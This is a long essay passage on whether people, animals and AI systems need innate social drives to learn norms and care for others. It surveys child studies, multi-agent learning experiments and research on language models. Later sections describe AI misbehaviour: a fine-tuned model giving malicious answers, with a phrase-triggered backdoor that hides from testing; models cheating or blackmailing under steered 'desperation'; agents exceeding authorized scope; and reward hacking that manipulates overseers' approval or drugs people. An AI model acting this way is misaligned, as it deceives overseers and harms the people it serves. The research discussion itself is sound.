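Children also learn by copying others, and they copy more than they need to. In 2005, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a puzzle box, using a demonstration that included unnecessary steps. When the box was transparent and those steps were visibly useless, the chimpanzees tended to skip them, but the children kept copying them.

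One explanation for why children copy pointless steps is that copying helps them learn. In 2007, Derek Lyons and colleagues reported that children kept copying such steps even after being trained to spot them and told to leave them out. The researchers concluded that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions as necessary to the result. This is sensible because children are surrounded by devices they don't understand. The other main explanation is that children copy to belong. In 2009, Harriet Over and Malinda Carpenter found that five-year-olds copied an adult more closely if they had just watched a video in which a group of moving shapes left another shape out. These findings are compatible, since a habit that exists because it helps children learn could still become stronger when they feel left out.

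Children sometimes object when somebody does a task differently from the way they saw an adult do it. In several experiments, children aged three or younger saw an adult move an object and then saw a puppet move it another way. Some protested, with words such as "Must go in there!" Many psychologists take this as a sign that the children had grasped a norm and wanted others to follow it.

Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, proposes a simpler explanation for the protests. The adult's action is familiar and the puppet's is unexpected, and young children dislike the unexpected. Adults have also rewarded them for copying, and they have learned that "No!" makes people stop. She notes that the children had seen the action only once, from one person, with no sign that anybody else approved of it. Researchers could test her explanation by first rewarding children for doing the opposite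 of what an adult does. If ordinary reward learning explains the protests, these children should then object when the puppet does the same as the adult. If they have an inherited drive to act like their group, the rewards should make little difference.

### The dispute over autism

In *The Social Motivation Theory of Autism* (2012), Coralie Chevallier and colleagues proposed that autistic people find social contact less rewarding from early in life. An infant who finds faces and voices less rewarding will pay less attention to them, and so get less practice at understanding people. On this theory, weak social motivation causes many of the social difficulties of autism, whereas other theories had treated those difficulties as the cause of the weak motivation. If the theory is right, autism is a clear case of a social drive affecting learning through attention.

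In *Being versus appearing socially uninterested* (2019), Vikram Jaswal and Nameera Akhtar dispute the evidence for weak social motivation in autistic people. They examine four behaviors often taken as signs of it: little eye contact, infrequent pointing, repetitive movements, and repeating what others say. Each has other possible explanations. Some autistic people report that eye contact is overwhelming or stops them from listening, and that they very much want friends. Repeating somebody's words can be a way of staying in a conversation. Jaswal and Akhtar add that if people treat a child as uninterested, they may approach him less, and he will then get less practice whatever his motives are.

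The experiments on wolves and dogs had a similar problem, because how much an animal looked at people depended on how soon it gave up on the food. Until researchers can measure social motivation separately from behavior such as eye contact, they can't use autism as a clean test of learning without that motivation. Even if autistic people did want less company, that wouldn't mean other people's suffering bothered them less.

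### How much of the wish to comply people inherit

Heyes's explanation of children's protests is part of a larger argument about how people come to follow norms. She opposes a 2006 theory by Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, who proposed that people inherit mental machinery devoted to norms. One component detects and learns the rules of the surrounding group. Another stores the rules and makes people want to follow them for their own sake and to punish violators. On this theory, people learn the content of a norm through teaching, but not the motive to obey it. An AI without this machinery would be in Learner A's position.

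Sripada and Stich argue that norms exist in every society, matter a great deal and appear early in childhood, and that people follow them even when they have nothing to gain, such as when they tip in restaurants they will never visit again. Heyes replies that none of this requires a mechanism that evolved for norms. Reading also matters a great deal in many societies, and it is far too recent to have evolved. Societies with similar problems could have arrived at norms independently. Early development would be evidence of inheritance only if children had had too little chance to learn, but adults constantly reveal their attitudes through passing remarks and emotional reactions.

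She also cites evidence that people learn norms through general learning mechanisms. Children who hear that one kind of music is common in a group disapprove of a member who listens to something else, and some say it isn't allowed. If children had a mechanism dedicated to learning what is right, they shouldn't so easily confuse what is right with what is common. In brain-imaging experiments, people rate faces or music and then find out whether others agree. Agreement activates the same reward system as food or money.

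According to Heyes, people inherit a "starter kit" that includes a tendency to attend to faces and voices, a greater sensitivity to social rewards than other primates have, and a larger general capacity to learn and remember. Conversation and other contact with people then build the rest, including guilt and shame. Her example of how a motive could form is a Victorian child who had to stand whenever an adult came into the room. At first the child stood because smiles and attention followed. The feeling of standing up accompanied those rewards so often that it became rewarding in itself.

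If this is right, ordinary reward learning can take a pupil from acquiring a rule to something like adopting it, which Minsky thought trial and error couldn't do. But the result may not last, because, as Byrnes argues, desires fade when nothing rewards them. In a simple model of reward learning, every repetition without a reward removes a fixed share of an action's learned value. If the share is a tenth, an action worth 1 while the smiles continued is worth about 0.35 after ten repetitions without one, and 0.12 after twenty. On Heyes's account, however, repetition can turn the action into a habit that no longer depends on reward, and people punish themselves through guilt and shame, so they need less enforcement from others.

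Some of Heyes's evidence suggests that reward often leads people to comply with a norm without adopting it. In economic games, people exposed to institutions that punish selfishness give more to other players, but they are no more likely to punish players who give too little. Heyes argues that if they had come to believe that giving was right, they would have both given more and punished more.

She accepts that people sometimes punish rule-breakers for its own sake, since some participants in experiments pay to do it even when the offender will never know. But she points out that people seldom give something up to punish an offence against a stranger when nobody is watching. In the laboratory an experimenter is always watching, and participants may want to make a good impression. If they do, a wish for approval explains part of what Sripada and Stich attribute to a special motive to enforce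 norms.

Approval could drive much of this learning. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that learning from approval and disapproval is safer and easier than learning by trial and error. A child who learns about poisonous mushrooms by eating them may die, while one whose parent scolds her only gets upset. A farmer whose crop fails can't easily tell whether the cause was the seed, the soil or his technique, but an experienced neighbour can frown at the technique while he is using it. The argument requires the teacher's interests to align at least partly with the pupil's, because a learner that responds to approval learns whatever the people around it approve of. A father has no reason to teach his son to farm badly, but a rival might have one.

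Heyes's starter kit includes sensitivity to social rewards, which is a small inherited social drive, although her theory is sometimes described as doing without any. Researchers dispute whether infants need even that. Stijovic, Siegel and colleagues reviewed 384 studies in *Defining Social Reward* and found no agreed definition of a social reward. Some researchers think people are born preferring happy faces and gentle touch. Others think these become rewarding because the people who provide them also provide food and shelter. If the second group is right, approval isn't a base drive even in humans. A hungry infant who depends on adults could learn to value their approval, much as Turing's pupil learned to fear the schoolmaster's anger.

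### How far this applies to machines

The studies are most informative about attending, where a small inherited difference can have large effects, as it does in puppies. They also show that animals and children can acquire a good deal from people even when their social motives are weak. There is much less evidence on adoption. The children Kochanska studied kept rules when alone, but their reasons seem to have involved their mothers. Nobody has shown whether a child without any social drive would do the same, because there are no such children to study.

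An AI could lack social drives completely, unlike any of the children or animals in these comparisons. Social drives are also hard to isolate in living pupils because other traits vary along with them. Children with callous-unemotional traits often respond unusually to punishment, and wolves are more persistent than dogs. In a machine, an engineer could in principle change concern for people and leave everything else alone. Every child and puppy also starts life depending on a caregiver for food and protection, which gives it a reason to care what the caregiver does. A machine doesn't get hungry, so if human infants learn to value approval through being fed, a machine can't learn to value it that way.

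The wolves' main problem was that they didn't pay much attention to people. A language model also avoids this problem, because in pretraining it has to process the text it is given, whether or not anything in the network is interested in people.

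## Whether machines learn from people without social motives

Researchers have tried teaching machines that lack social drives. Many of the experiments use simulated agents, which are programs that move around a small artificial world and learn from a score. The score usually depends only on what the agent itself achieves, so each agent starts out as Learner A. Most of the teachers are stand-ins for people, such as programs that already know the task.

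### Getting an agent to watch

Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, put novice agents into a grid world with experts. The grid had three identical-looking goal tiles with a hidden correct order. An agent earned 1 point for the first tile it reached and 1 for each later tile it visited in the correct order, but lost 1.5 for each tile it visited out of order. After the first tile, a novice that picked between the other two at random would be right half the time and lose an average of 0.25 points per tile. Novices that trained alone learned to collect the first point and stop, and so did ordinary novices that could see experts scoring by visiting the tiles in order.

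Watching didn't help the agents because they learned only from their own rewards. A standard policy-gradient agent changes its weights in proportion to the sum, over the steps of an episode, of ∇log π(a|s) × R, where π(a|s) is the probability it gave to the action it took and R is the reward it received afterward. If the agent sees an expert open a door with a key but gets no reward itself in that episode, every R is 0, so the sum is 0 and the agent learns nothing from what it saw.

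Ndousse and colleagues therefore gave the novices a second task, predicting what they would see next. Training penalized the average difference between the predicted view and the actual one. Experts appear in the view, so the network can't predict well without representing what they tend to do. In most training runs, novices with this extra task scored higher than the experts. They waited while an expert incurred the penalties of finding the order, and then followed it. Novices that had the prediction task but no expert to watch still failed.

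The researchers had also designed the world to favor learning from others. Agents changed color as they collected points, so a novice could see who was doing well. Without the penalty for wrong tiles, the novices found the order by trial and error and didn't come to rely on the experts.

A team at DeepMind then built a three-dimensional version of the game, with hills, obstacles and colored spheres to visit in a hidden order. The team described it in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), and a peer-reviewed version followed as *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023). To measure how much an agent got from an expert, they compared its scores with the expert present throughout (A_full), present for the first half (A_half) and absent (A_solo), all relative to the expert's own score E:

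CT = ½(A_full − A_solo)/E + ½(A_half − A_solo)/E

An agent that ignores the expert gets a CT near 0. One that can only follow gets about 0.75, because it matches the expert while the expert is there but scores nothing after the expert leaves. One that follows and then continues from memory gets close to 1.

The team then removed one ingredient at a time and repeated the training ten times for each. Agents with no expert, no memory or no training signal for attending to the expert failed to solve even part of the task. That signal penalized agents for wrongly predicting the expert's position. Agents whose expert never disappeared during training learned to follow it sooner than those whose expert sometimes did, but they couldn't continue without it.

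The agents trained only with scripted experts, but they could also learn from recordings of a person playing. They reached a CT of 0.85 with four spheres and no obstacles. Each task had two equally good routes, and the agents consistently took the one they had been shown. They were therefore getting information from the expert, not just behaving differently because an expert was present.

When the DeepMind team trained agents in one small, flat world, the agents first learned to follow the expert, then to remember the route, and finally to work out the order by themselves. Their cultural transmission score (CT) rose towards 1 and then fell back towards 0. CT stayed above 0.7 when the world grew as the agents improved, because there was always something they couldn't easily find out alone. This pattern follows from Cannell's argument, since a toddler who can reach every toy herself no longer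 needs her father to fetch them.

The attention signal could count as a small social drive, because it concerns another agent and comes before any teaching. But it only trains the network to track where the other agent is, and it offers no reward for company or for pleasing the expert. The survey *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024) relates the signal to joint attention, in which two people attend to the same thing together. The signal is closer to the infant's tendency to look at faces, which Heyes includes in her starter kit, than to a wish for approval.

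Later work suggests that the right experience can replace this signal. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes agents trained on their own reward "without any additional losses". An agent made several attempts at each task alongside a partner that knew the answer. The share of time the partner was visible fell evenly from 100% in the first attempt to 0% in the last. The researchers also made the partner err occasionally so that agents wouldn't rely on it blindly. After training, each generation of agents watched the best of the generation before. The last generation did better than single agents with the same total experience.

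Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, found no such benefit in a richer world modeled on Minecraft, where agents collect materials, make tools and fight off zombies. Agents that couldn't see the experts averaged 15.44 of 22 achievements. Agents that could see them averaged 14.44, or 15.44 when they also had a prediction task like the one Ndousse and colleagues used. CT was about zero either way. However, the experts averaged only 15.84, so even matching them would have raised CT by only about 0.025, well within the margin of error. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether these agents could learn from someone much better than they were. In a related experiment without experts, about nine times in ten agents used crafting tables that other agents had built, so they benefited from the others' work without necessarily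 learning anything from them.

An agent can therefore learn to attend to an expert without any motive that concerns the expert's feelings or opinions. The expert has to know something that is hard to find out alone, and the training has to make the network represent the expert's behavior. The DeepMind team prove a simple case of the first condition. If a learner can see everything that determines its reward, and stores a separate value for every situation, an expert's behavior makes no difference to what it learns. A machine with better information than people about everything relevant to its goals would be in roughly this position.

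### Copying an expert's values

An agent that attends to an expert might learn more than a route. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) simulated learners searching a board of 100 squares for four sites worth 0, 25, 50 and 75 points. An expert was present for the first ten rounds and absent for the next ten. Some learners added a bonus to the value of any move they saw the expert make. Others mixed their own choices with a tendency to move towards the expert. None of them tried to infer what the expert wanted or believed.

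Both kinds of social learner did better than solitary learners while the expert was present, and those with the bonus continued to do well after it left. Among the learners that had only moved towards the expert, those that had built an internal map of the board then overtook everyone else, while those without a map fell below the solitary learners. Most of the social learners also ended up with values closer to the expert's than solitary learners did, though nobody had shown them those values directly.

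A value here is a forecast of how much reward a move will bring the learner. The expert and the learner earned points from the same sites, so the expert's choices were good evidence of what would reward the learner. In a second experiment, the researchers swapped the rewards at two sites after the expert had gone. The copied values misled the learners at first, but those with a map recovered. Learners who had adopted the expert's aims would have had a reason to keep visiting the old site, but these learners had used the expert's choices only as evidence of where to find rewards.

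Success at a task also doesn't require agents to adopt one another's conventions. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), populations of ten agents invented words for objects and had to make their partners understand which object they meant. Agents with no built-in incentive to imitate communicated very well, with the highest success rate in three of the four settings, but their vocabularies were significantly less alike than those of agents with such an incentive. An agent whose only incentive is to be understood can learn that different neighbors use different words for the same object. A learner can likewise cope with many human customs without following them, so a designer who wants a machine to share a community's customs may have to reward conformity separately.

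### The curious robots

Curiosity need not concern people. Stefik and Price judged in 2024 that machines developing from innate abilities through experience had not yet gone beyond what children can do before they are toddlers. A more recent experiment from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) shows how curiosity can help such a machine learn to understand commands. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) simulated a robot with two wheels, an arm, a simple camera and a sense of touch. A "command voice" told the robot to do something to one of two objects, such as pushing a red pillar to the left. Whenever the robot completed any possible command, even one it had not been given, a second voice told it what it had just done.

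The robot learned to choose movements that maximized the sum of a reward for carrying out the command, the randomness of its movements, and curiosity. Tinker and colleagues defined curiosity as information gain, or how far a new observation changed the robot's beliefs about its situation. If the robot expected a pillar to fall, it gained almost no information when the pillar fell and more when the pillar rolled away instead.

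Six verbs, six colors and five shapes made 180 possible commands. Tinker and colleagues trained ten robots on 60 of these and tested them on the other 120. After 60,000 rounds of training, the robots with full curiosity carried out 85.1% of the untrained commands, and the robots without it carried out 41%. With twice as much training, the robots without curiosity reached 80.8%. Curiosity therefore made learning much faster but wasn't essential. The variety of commands was also important. With only 48 possible commands, even curious robots carried out fewer than a third of the untrained ones.

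In OIST's *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language*, Tinker says the robots knocked objects over halfway through training, although no command called for it. He thinks this play helped them learn. OIST also says the curious robots appear to genuinely understand language. That description is generous, because the robots followed three-word commands in an arena with two objects.

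The experiment partly addresses Byrnes's doubt that a curious learner would be interested in people. The robots did best when they were curious about the voice describing their actions as well as about what they saw and felt. But the arena contained little besides the two objects and the voices, so a robot in a house full of pebbles and running water might still ignore the voice.

The robots obeyed commands because they had a separate reward for doing so, not because they were curious. In another experiment, the researchers swapped the rewards for two commands, so that a robot told to watch the magenta pillar had to go near the green pole, and vice versa. Nine out of ten robots first learned these exceptions, then lost them as they picked up the general meaning of the words, and later relearned them, much as children say "went", then "goed", then "went" again. Success on the exceptions varied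 widely and averaged 51%. The more successful robots had learned to act against the plain meaning of a command because they were rewarded for it, and had acquired the language without any wish to do what the speaker meant.

### Language models as pupils

Pretrained language models can learn to follow instructions from few examples. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues trained a pretrained model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of requests and answers, with no human ratings. People judged its answers to be as good as or better than those of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43% of cases.

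In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024), Hewitt, Liu and colleagues went further and trained a model on answers alone, without the requests. The model still learned to follow instructions, and its answers won a little over 40% of comparisons with those of a model trained on both requests and answers, where 50% would have meant a tie. Because the model saw no requests during this training, it must have already learned in pretraining which answers go with which requests. The training brought out that knowledge by showing the model what sort of text to write. This fits the account of assistants as characters selected from those a model has learned to play.

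Following a request is easier than learning from a teacher who says the first attempt was wrong. Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, note that language models often struggle to use corrections in a conversation. After each of the teacher's turns, they measured how much probability a model called Gemma gave to the right answer. For the ordinary version of Gemma, this probability showed no clear trend over the conversation.

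They then trained it as a student. A teacher model that knew the answer to a difficult math problem, or could see test results, commented on the student's attempts for up to four turns. The student received a reward only if it reached the correct answer, and a smaller one if it took longer. It received no reward for pleasing the teacher or being polite. After this training, the student did use corrections, and it kept improving over conversations of up to ten turns. Students trained on math became better at using feedback on code, and vice versa, so they had learned something general about using a teacher. The teacher didn't have to be stronger than the student, and could be a copy of the same model.

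The improvement carried over to math problems that a user reveals piece by piece. The original model solved 62.7% of these, compared with 92.0% when it saw the whole problem at once. Ordinary reward training, without conversations, raised the 62.7% only to 63.7%. Conversational training raised it to 69.9%, which still left most of the gap.

The students rarely asked questions, and they were slow to discover that asking a teacher who knew the answer would often help them earn the reward. Cook and colleagues got better results by first training a student on conversations into which they had inserted useful questions. After this and the reward training, the model was more than five times as likely as before to ask for clarification when a problem was incomplete. The best strategy in an assistance game may include asking questions, but these results suggest that a real learner may need examples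 before it finds that strategy, even when asking would raise its score.

Language models can also learn from one another, but here the evidence is less favorable. In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) gave groups of ten agents a choice of 25 options with different average payoffs, like slot machines. Each agent played for its own reward over 100 rounds. In each round it had a fixed budget of tokens (fragments of text) for thinking and acting, and it could use some to see what another agent had just chosen and earned. A simple hand-written algorithm earned about 26 points more in total when it could look at others. Three language models gained no clear advantage from this when token use was held equal. They earned an estimated 30% to 52% less reward per token than when they worked alone, though only the largest drop was statistically reliable.

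The agents in social groups failed even though they usually chose good agents to copy. For the model with the largest drop, the copied option was better than the best one the agent had found for itself in 93% of comparable cases. But once a few good options were visible, most agents settled on them and stopped looking for better ones. Another model's agents spent so long deciding whether and whom to copy that they failed to act in 19% of rounds, compared with 2% when they were alone. Correcting these two problems didn't make the social groups outperform the solitary ones.

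In a second experiment, the agents wrote instructions for themselves and could copy one another's. With copying, one model found useful instructions sooner and another used a third fewer tokens on learning, but neither clearly did better than independent learners at the same cost. Jha and colleagues conclude that copying makes these models' learning more efficient but not yet more effective.

The evidence on whether learners can acquire knowledge and skills without social motives is clearer for machines than for children and animals. Machines can learn routes, words, skills and ways of answering without being rewarded for caring about the source. They often lack judgment about when to ask, copy or search for themselves. Cook and colleagues improved one part of this judgment by training a model for it, without giving the model a wish for approval.

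### Whether training changes aims

None of the simulated agents had to adopt anyone else's aims, because their teachers' behavior helped the agents achieve aims they already had. AssistanceZero acted on another player's wishes only because its designers scored it on how well it met them. The most relevant evidence on whether machines adopt people's aims comes from language models, whose later training can change their behavior well beyond what the lessons covered.

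In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with code that contained undisclosed security holes. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave no such answers. The effect largely disappeared when the requests in the training examples asked for insecure code, as the account of selected characters predicts.

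Training on one kind of harmful act made the model act as if it had broader harmful aims. If it had stored the lesson as just another fact about code, as Learner A stores a rule about toys, only its code should have changed. Teachers could hope that training on kind acts generalizes as widely. But an automatic procedure changed the model's weights; the model didn't reason from an example to a new aim, as a pupil might after an explanation. The procedure would have changed the weights whether or not anything in the model cared about the trainer.

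Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. It gave malicious answers to other questions only when they included that phrase, so someone who tested it without the phrase would have thought it harmless.

The text a model is pretrained on also affects its later dispositions. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by pretraining models with 6.9 billion weights on different amounts of text about AI systems behaving well or badly. Extra text about badly behaved AIs made the models choose harmful actions more often, while extra text about well-behaved ones reduced the rate from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these differences but didn't remove them. This supports the advice of Marks and colleagues to include stories about admirable AIs in training data, although the models were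 choosing between options in written scenarios, which is easier than behaving well when something is at stake.

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, April 2026) describes patterns of activity in a finished model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, that corresponded to concepts of particular emotions, such as fear or calm. Artificially strengthening some of these patterns changed the model's behavior. For instance, strengthening the desperation pattern made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks or to resort to blackmail in a test scenario.

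A model needs concepts of emotions just to predict what frightened people write. But the model's patterns for emotions also affected what it did when it acted as the assistant, and affecting behaviour is part of what a drive does. This is some of the best evidence so far that pretraining can give a model something that works like human motivation without anyone specifying it. The study doesn't show that the model feels anything. It also doesn't show that the model has a stable concern for other people, since a pattern for desperation can make it more likely to harm them.

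During 2026, several developers reported that agents they had trained to stay within limits had exceeded their authorized scope. These failures show that capable agents can break limits they were taught to respect when pursuing a task, but they don't show whether the agents lacked concern for people or had some concern that the task outweighed.

Training can therefore change a language model's aims, or at least broad dispositions that look like aims, without anyone first installing a social drive by hand. This counts against the claim that designers must specify such a drive before teaching can work. These studies don't settle whether a learner needs a social drive, because pretraining may already have given every model in them something like one.

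A better test would start with a model pretrained on material almost unrelated to human feelings, such as proofs, code and weather records. Researchers could teach it enough language to follow a lesson, then give it the same examples of kind behavior as an ordinary model. If it generalized from them as widely as the ordinary model did, a prior social drive would look unnecessary. If it learned only the examples, Yudkowsky's comparison with the lizard that grows no fur would look much stronger. The language lessons would be hard to design, though, because most ordinary sentences about people already contain information about what those people want.

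## Specifying empathy or care as the base drive

Pretraining on human writing may leave a model with something like a social drive, but nobody chooses which one. Designers who don't want to leave a machine's care for people to chance would have to write that drive themselves. In the toy example, they would write the rule that subtracts 1.5 from Learner C's reward when the toy's owner is distressed. Making the reward function detect the owner's distress is much harder than writing down the number.

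### A concept without a label

Byrnes believes that the human cortex learns its whole picture of the world from scratch, as a vast collection of unlabeled patterns. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he imagines a typical entry as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". If a machine learns this way, some combination of its patterns will eventually stand for "this person is in pain". The grounding problem is hard because the programmers wrote the reward function before training, when no such combination existed, and they can't find the combination afterward just by looking at the numbers.

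Byrnes gives a human example in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, from the same series as *Two paths forward*. His acquaintance Rita says something about politics that implies she thinks he's stupid, and it stings. His genes can't have wired the neurons that represent her remark to the sting, because those neurons acquired their meaning during his lifetime. Saying that he learned the connection doesn't help much either, because a learning algorithm needs something to correct it, and so some part of his brain would already have to detect when he had been insulted.

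Newly hatched geese solve a simpler version of the problem. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on whatever mother-like object it sees and then follows it around. Byrnes suggests a possible mechanism, though he says he hasn't read the literature deeply. An innate visual detector, crude enough to accept a boot or a box, signals that the mother is in view. This signal trains a second circuit to recognize that particular mother. The training stops when the critical period ends, so a gosling that has learned to treat a boot as its mother can't correct the mistake. From then on, the second circuit reports how closely the current view matches what it learned. Its output runs along a fixed connection, so the gosling's innate drives can use it without interpreting anything else the gosling has learned about the world.

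### Hibbard's smiling faces

In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed something similar for machines. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. People would supply the labels for this training, since they can say which photographs show somebody happy. Engineers would then hard-wire the trained recognizer into a much more intelligent machine, which would get a reward when people were happy and a penalty when they were unhappy.

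As Loosemore recounts in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Yudkowsky imagined such a recognizer, a network trained to tell smiling faces from frowning ones, and suggested that it might also respond to a tiny picture of a smiley face. An AI that got its reward from this network would behave well during development, when making real people smile was its best way to earn reward. Once it had the technology, it might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied in 2006 that this AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet unable to tell a smiley face from a human face.

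Hibbard overlooks in his reply the difference between what the AI knows and what its reward function responds to. Saccharin tastes sweet even to someone who knows it isn't sugar. An AI could likewise understand exactly what a smiley face is while its hard-wired recognizer kept rewarding it for making more of them.

Hibbard also thought that anyone able to build a superintelligence could build a recognizer that such pictures wouldn't fool. That is easier to believe now than in 2006, since current models readily distinguish a drawing from a person. Yudkowsky objected in 2011 that even a million labeled pictures wouldn't rule out every object a superintelligence might construct to set off the recognizer. He added that if the recognizer did somehow exclude all the fakes, the AI would still want as many smiling human faces as the available matter could make. Better recognition may deal with the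 first objection, but it does little about the second, since a real person may be smiling because someone has drugged her.

Loosemore sides with Hibbard and suggests another safeguard: having the AI check its plans with its programmers. Yudkowsky had considered this and worried that the AI would rewire the programmers' brains so that they approved. Loosemore asks why the AI would do that without first asking whether it was all right. This is a good question if the check comes before every action and outranks the reward. But an AI that has to ask can still choose how to describe its plan, and a reward for approval would favor whichever description the programmers liked best.

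Loosemore objects more broadly that these stories assume a mind with one explicit goal, which it interprets completely literally. He prefers a design in which many weak constraints jointly determine what the system does, as he thinks they do in people, so that no single misreading can control its behavior. He conceded that nobody had built a complete AI this way. Even so, Hibbard's proposal makes all the reward depend on one recognizer.

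### Reading somebody else's feelings

Signals such as pain reach the brain along fixed wires, so nobody has to label a person's own feelings for them. Byrnes thinks evolution also used these signals to help the brain identify other people's feelings. Suppose a circuit has learned from experience which patterns in your cortex go with getting punched in the stomach, and makes you cringe when they are active. Watching someone else get punched activates some of the same patterns, so you cringe slightly. Byrnes calls this quick, involuntary echo a transient empathetic simulation. It gives the innate part of the brain a usable signal about another person's feelings.

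Some researchers think this overlap produces care with little else needed. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), Beren Millidge argues that a brain has to guess how rewarding a new situation will be from its resemblance to familiar ones. Since "he is happy" resembles "I am happy", a brain with purely selfish rewards could end up valuing both.

In *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), Byrnes answers that tofu resembles feta too, but nobody likes feta because they like tofu. Once a child tastes feta, her brain corrects its guess about whether she will like it. Her brain should also correct its guesses about what she will feel when she watches other people. Suppose a baby values a hug at 1 and, because the two are similar, values seeing someone else get a hug at 0.4. If learning halves the second value each time she watches a hug without being hugged herself, it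 will be about 0.01 after five hugs.

Byrnes therefore thinks the brain must have a way to prevent this correction. In his 2024 account, innate detectors for faces, voices and similar cues raise a flag that means, roughly, "thinking of a person". While the flag is up, attention briefly shifts away from one's own bodily sensations, and the circuit that reads feelings stops learning but keeps giving readings. Because it has learned only from its owner's feelings, it never learns to ignore other people's. In Byrnes's hypothetical example, one circuit learns that meetings with his tyrannical boss, Zoe, are stressful for him. A separate circuit, trained on how his own stress feels, responds when Zoe seems stressed.

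Recognizing another person's feelings does not require goodwill toward them. Noticing that somebody is happy can make a friend glad, a rival envious and an angry person angrier. One reader of *Against empathy-by-default* described winning a strategy game at the last minute, vividly imagining the opponent's dismay, and smiling.

What the reading does to a person must therefore depend on something else, which Byrnes thinks is an innate setting that marks the other person as friend or enemy. He adds that physiological arousal, which tracks how much the encounter matters, makes the effect stronger or weaker. A rough formula for his proposal would be

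reward = f × a × p

where p is how much pleasure the other person seems to feel (negative for displeasure), a is arousal, and f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. If p is −0.6 and a is 0.5, a friend's pain (f = 1) costs you 0.3, and an enemy's pain (f = −1) earns you 0.3. The friend's case is Sympathy Reward, unless the friend is thinking about you, when it becomes Approval Reward. Byrnes suggests that a machine's designers could simply keep f positive, which would remove schadenfreude. He is a little worried that a machine lacking a major human emotion might be worse at reading people who have it.

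Byrnes is confident that the brain contains innate detectors and circuits that learn from them. He is less sure how the brain reads other people's feelings, and he calls his specific social circuits speculative. He cites an experiment in which rats freed trapped companions only when they felt friendly toward them, but admits that something simpler, like an innate liking for the squeak of a happy rat, might explain such behavior. A preprint version from May 2026 still presents the account as a sketch.

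### Three ingredients for a machine

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes asks how programmers could build Sympathy Reward into a machine. He assumes that somebody has worked out how to make an AI that learns as the brain does, and that its programmers can choose any reward function. He lists three ingredients and possible ways to supply each.

The machine needs concepts of human emotions that its reward function can read. Designers could copy the brain's method by giving the machine humanlike emotions, so that its own feelings supply the labels. Or they could let it watch people, for instance in many YouTube videos, until it forms concepts of their emotions, then find those concepts in the network and label them. They could also try to write the concepts in by hand, but Byrnes suspects that this doesn't make sense. The emotions are easy to list, but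 the machine has to learn how fear looks and sounds and what tends to cause it.

Byrnes leans toward searching and labeling. Researchers can already do some of this with language models. Anthropic, for example, found patterns for fear, calm and desperation in Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a label accurate enough for a study may not be accurate enough for a reward function, because the machine will seek situations where errors in the label increase its reward. He also points out that nobody has a complete account of human emotions to check the labels against.

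The labels raise another problem, which Byrnes calls "the visceral reaction updating dilemma". Suppose programmers label the machine's concept of pain in January and never update the label. The machine's concepts change as it learns, so by December the labeled pattern may no longer mean pain. If the programmers keep correcting the label with new examples instead, the machine will learn to bring about whatever is labeled painless in those examples. With new technology, that could be quite different from what the programmers meant. The gosling's label and Hibbard's hard-wired recognizer both stay fixed. Byrnes finds both options intuitively unacceptable, but says he would mostly keep updating the label if he had to choose.

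The machine also has to use these concepts when it notices or thinks about a person, and Byrnes sees no plausible way to ensure this except by copying the brain. Ordinary machine learning can already detect faces and speech, so a detector could direct the machine's attention to what the person is feeling. He would also give the machine a small reward for paying attention to people.

That reward may be more important than it sounds. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes points out that when another person's suffering is unpleasant, one can get relief by ending the suffering or by looking away. People also persuade themselves that the sufferer is fine, or unimportant, or an enemy. Because this is so easy, he finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend than that they avoid one. He thinks part of the answer is that people like to imagine others admiring their compassion.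 Learner C could avoid losing 1.5 by taking the toy and leaving the room before the owner starts to cry, unless thinking of her distress also hurts.

Finally, these thoughts about people's feelings have to trigger reward. Byrnes would have the machine watch videos of people and also talk to people live. He expects videos to be enough for Sympathy Reward, since the machine can see somebody's joy or pain without taking part. Videos can't produce Approval Reward, because nobody in them is reacting to the machine.

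Nobody has tried this plan, and the kind of AI it is for doesn't exist yet. Byrnes says he hates the overall approach he currently favors and expects it to fail, though less badly than the others he has considered.

### Happiness by force

Suppose he got all this to work. Learner C loses 1.5 when the owner is distressed, but nothing when she merely doesn't get what she wants. If C could give her a syrup that kept her drowsy and content, and would lose 0.2 by doing so, taking the toy would be worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and leaving it would still be worth 0. So C would take the toy and give her the syrup.

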